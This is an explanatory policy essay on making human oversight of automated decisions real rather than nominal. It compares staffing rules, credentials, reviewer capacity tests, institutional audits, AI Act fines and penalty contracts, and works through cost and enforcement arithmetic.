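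ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, lets each author submit up to 20 papers, but only one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. By STOC's count, ICLR's submissions still tripled in a year, from 20,000 to 60,000. A limit of 20 affects very few people. The limit of one is stricter, but it restricts newcomers because reviewers don't know them, regardless of the quality of their work.

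An employer could copy these rules. If it closed each vacancy after 100 applications, the recruiter with 13.4 open jobs would read about 1,340 applications instead of 3,400, taking 112 hours instead of 283. The other applicants would lose their chance because they applied late, which is hardly fairer than losing it to a bad algorithm. A welfare office can't limit applications this way if everyone who qualifies has a right to claim.

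An organization can limit its software to issuing only as many decisions a day as its reviewers can read. Two reviewers who spend five minutes on each case can get through 192 in an eight-hour day. If 400 cases arrive that day, the backlog grows by 208. The delay can hurt claimants who need the money now. But managers and claimants can see a growing queue, whereas they may not notice the errors that hurried reviewers let through.

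### What could lawmakers require?

Lawmakers could also change what they ask of organisations that use AI. The table compares five options.

| Option | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum staffing | About 22 FTE to keep four people on duty around the clock | People can be present without checking anything |
| Set credentials | Higher pay and a smaller pool of candidates | A qualification doesn't measure how many errors someone catches |
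| Proof of capacity before deployment | About 208 hours of review for one realistic test | People may perform better in a test than in ordinary work |
| Institutional review | A few analysts, plus data on outcomes | It doesn't help the individual who got the wrong decision |
| Penalties for nominal oversight | Inspections, lawsuits and insurance | Somebody has to prove that the oversight wasn't real |

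American nuclear power stations have had minimum staffing rules for decades. A station with one running reactor must have at least two senior operators and two other operators on each shift, all licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An inspector can check this in minutes. A fixed minimum suits a control room, where the equipment and the emergencies change little from year to year, but AI systems differ far more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems that were about equally accurate but still needed different amounts of review, so a single staffing ratio would be wrong for at least one of them.

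Germany has set credentials for the "technical supervisors" of driverless vehicles, who can switch a vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. Its 2022 ordinance required an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a relevant field, along with a driving licence and special training. It set no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, so a well-qualified person could still have too many to oversee.

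Credentials can also test the wrong skill. An engineer may understand why a self-driving car's sensor failed, but deciding whether the car should pass a badly parked van mostly takes driving skill. For medicine, California was able to rely on existing licences. Recruiters have no equivalent, and a new certificate might show only that someone had taken a short AI course.

### Testing the reviewers before the software goes live

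A regulator could instead make deployers prove that their reviewers can handle the expected workload. Green wants something similar from public agencies, and the nuclear industry has a precedent for it. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, tested crews in a simulator to show that three operators could run up to 12 of its reactors from one control room. The nuclear regulator accepted the plan in 2021, allowing a smaller minimum crew than the standard rules require because NuScale had evidence for that particular design.

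For AI, the test could involve planting errors among the decisions that reviewers check. To keep errors about as rare as in the opening example, an employer that plants 50 needs 2,500 decisions, which take 208 hours to read at five minutes each. That is more than the 160 hours a year that the European Commission assumed for all human oversight of an average system. A large bank can spare the staff time, but a firm with 20 employees can't. The provider could run one test for all its small customers, but that would test the provider's reviewers rather than the customers'.

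The employer would also have to repeat the test after major updates. Otherwise the employer could pass with fresh, well-briefed reviewers and then double their workload. Legislators could add the test results to the assessments that Article 27 of the AI Act already requires, though most private employers don't have to do those assessments.

### Reviewing the system instead of the cases

Institutional review needs the fewest people. It is a form of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, and can show, for instance, whether a system treats different groups fairly. They want it used alongside review of individual outputs, with an expert in the field looking at borderline cases.

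Such a review can find errors that are invisible in any single case. Suppose 10,000 of an employer's 100,000 applicants have taken career breaks. The software invites 8% of them to interview but 10% of equally qualified applicants without a break, so about 200 people miss an interview. A recruiter who opens one of their files sees a plausible rejection, but an analyst can find the gap in a day by comparing the two rates, provided the employer has recorded who took a break.

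The analyst can't tell which 200 of the 9,200 rejected applicants should have had an interview. The employer can fix the software for the next round, but it can't correct those 200 decisions without reading the applications. Institutional review also can't replace a doctor where the law requires one for each refusal. It is probably the best use of very scarce experts where the law allows it, but it is a poor substitute for an appeal.

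### Making nominal oversight expensive

The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, when a large company breaches its oversight duties. Whether such fines are enough to deter companies depends on how likely the authorities are to notice a breach. For the employer with 100,000 applications, having people read all of them takes 5.2 FTE, or about €341,000 a year at the average personnel cost in the information and communication sector. Real oversight is cheaper than nominal oversight only if the fine exceeds €6.8 million when the chance of being fined is 5% a year, or €34 million when it is 1%.

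Bauer instead proposes relying on contracts in which a company that sells AI-assisted work promises to pay its client a penalty if the work fails. An outsider can see that a company has appointed and trained its overseers, but not whether they could overturn a bad output. In a study Bauer cites of 40 clinicians diagnosing knee injuries from MRI scans, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The promise of a penalty could show that a company's human oversight is real, because a competitor with nominal oversight would have to pay too often to make the same promise.

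The penalty has to be larger than the loss because the client can't always prove the failure:

*smallest sufficient penalty = value of the work ÷ chance of proving a failure*

If the work is worth €100,000 and the client has an 85% chance of proving a failure, the penalty must be at least €118,000. If the client's checker uses the same underlying model as the seller, it will overlook some of the same errors. Suppose this hides 40% of the failures that the client could otherwise have proved. The chance of proof then falls to 51%, and the minimum penalty rises to €196,000, almost twice the loss.

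Courts may refuse to enforce such a large penalty. American courts generally limit penalties to reasonable compensation. English courts have been more flexible since a UK Supreme Court ruling in 2015, and will enforce a larger sum if it isn't out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Based on a series of cases about default interest on a loan, Bauer assumes they would accept up to four times the loss.

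This creates a circular problem. In the model, a court protects the client's interest in real oversight only if penalties are large enough for companies to sell it, and they are large enough only if companies expect courts to enforce them:

*next expected multiple = 1 + 3 × share of cases in which the current multiple is sufficient*

The multiple is the penalty divided by the loss, and its tipping point is 1.77. If companies expect courts to enforce less than that, the multiple eventually falls to 1 and the promise no longer distinguishes real oversight from nominal oversight. If they expect more, the multiple rises to 4. For example, an expected multiple of 1.5 is sufficient in only about 1% of Bauer's cases, so expectations fall towards 1.03. An expected multiple of 2.5 is sufficient in about 77%, and expectations rise towards 3.3.

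Losing insurance cover can push a market below the tipping point. Some insurers began excluding generative AI from their cover in January 2026, which leaves companies less able to pay large penalties. In the model, if cover disappears for long enough, expectations collapse and don't recover when it returns. Bauer therefore thinks that a modest insurance backstop now would be worth more than generous cover later.

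The numbers come from Bauer's calibration, not from observed contracts for AI oversight, and Bauer runs a compliance firm. A court ruling against the central premise would remove the higher outcome in that country. Companies might also avoid the problem by writing the penalty as a price reduction, which English courts don't review in the same way. The AI Act will require providers and deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six months, which should make proof easier, though nobody has measured by how much.

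Contracts also protect only the people who sign them. If an employer buys a hiring tool under a contract with a penalty clause and the tool wrongly rejects someone, the employer may collect the penalty, but the applicant, who has no contract with the seller, gets nothing.
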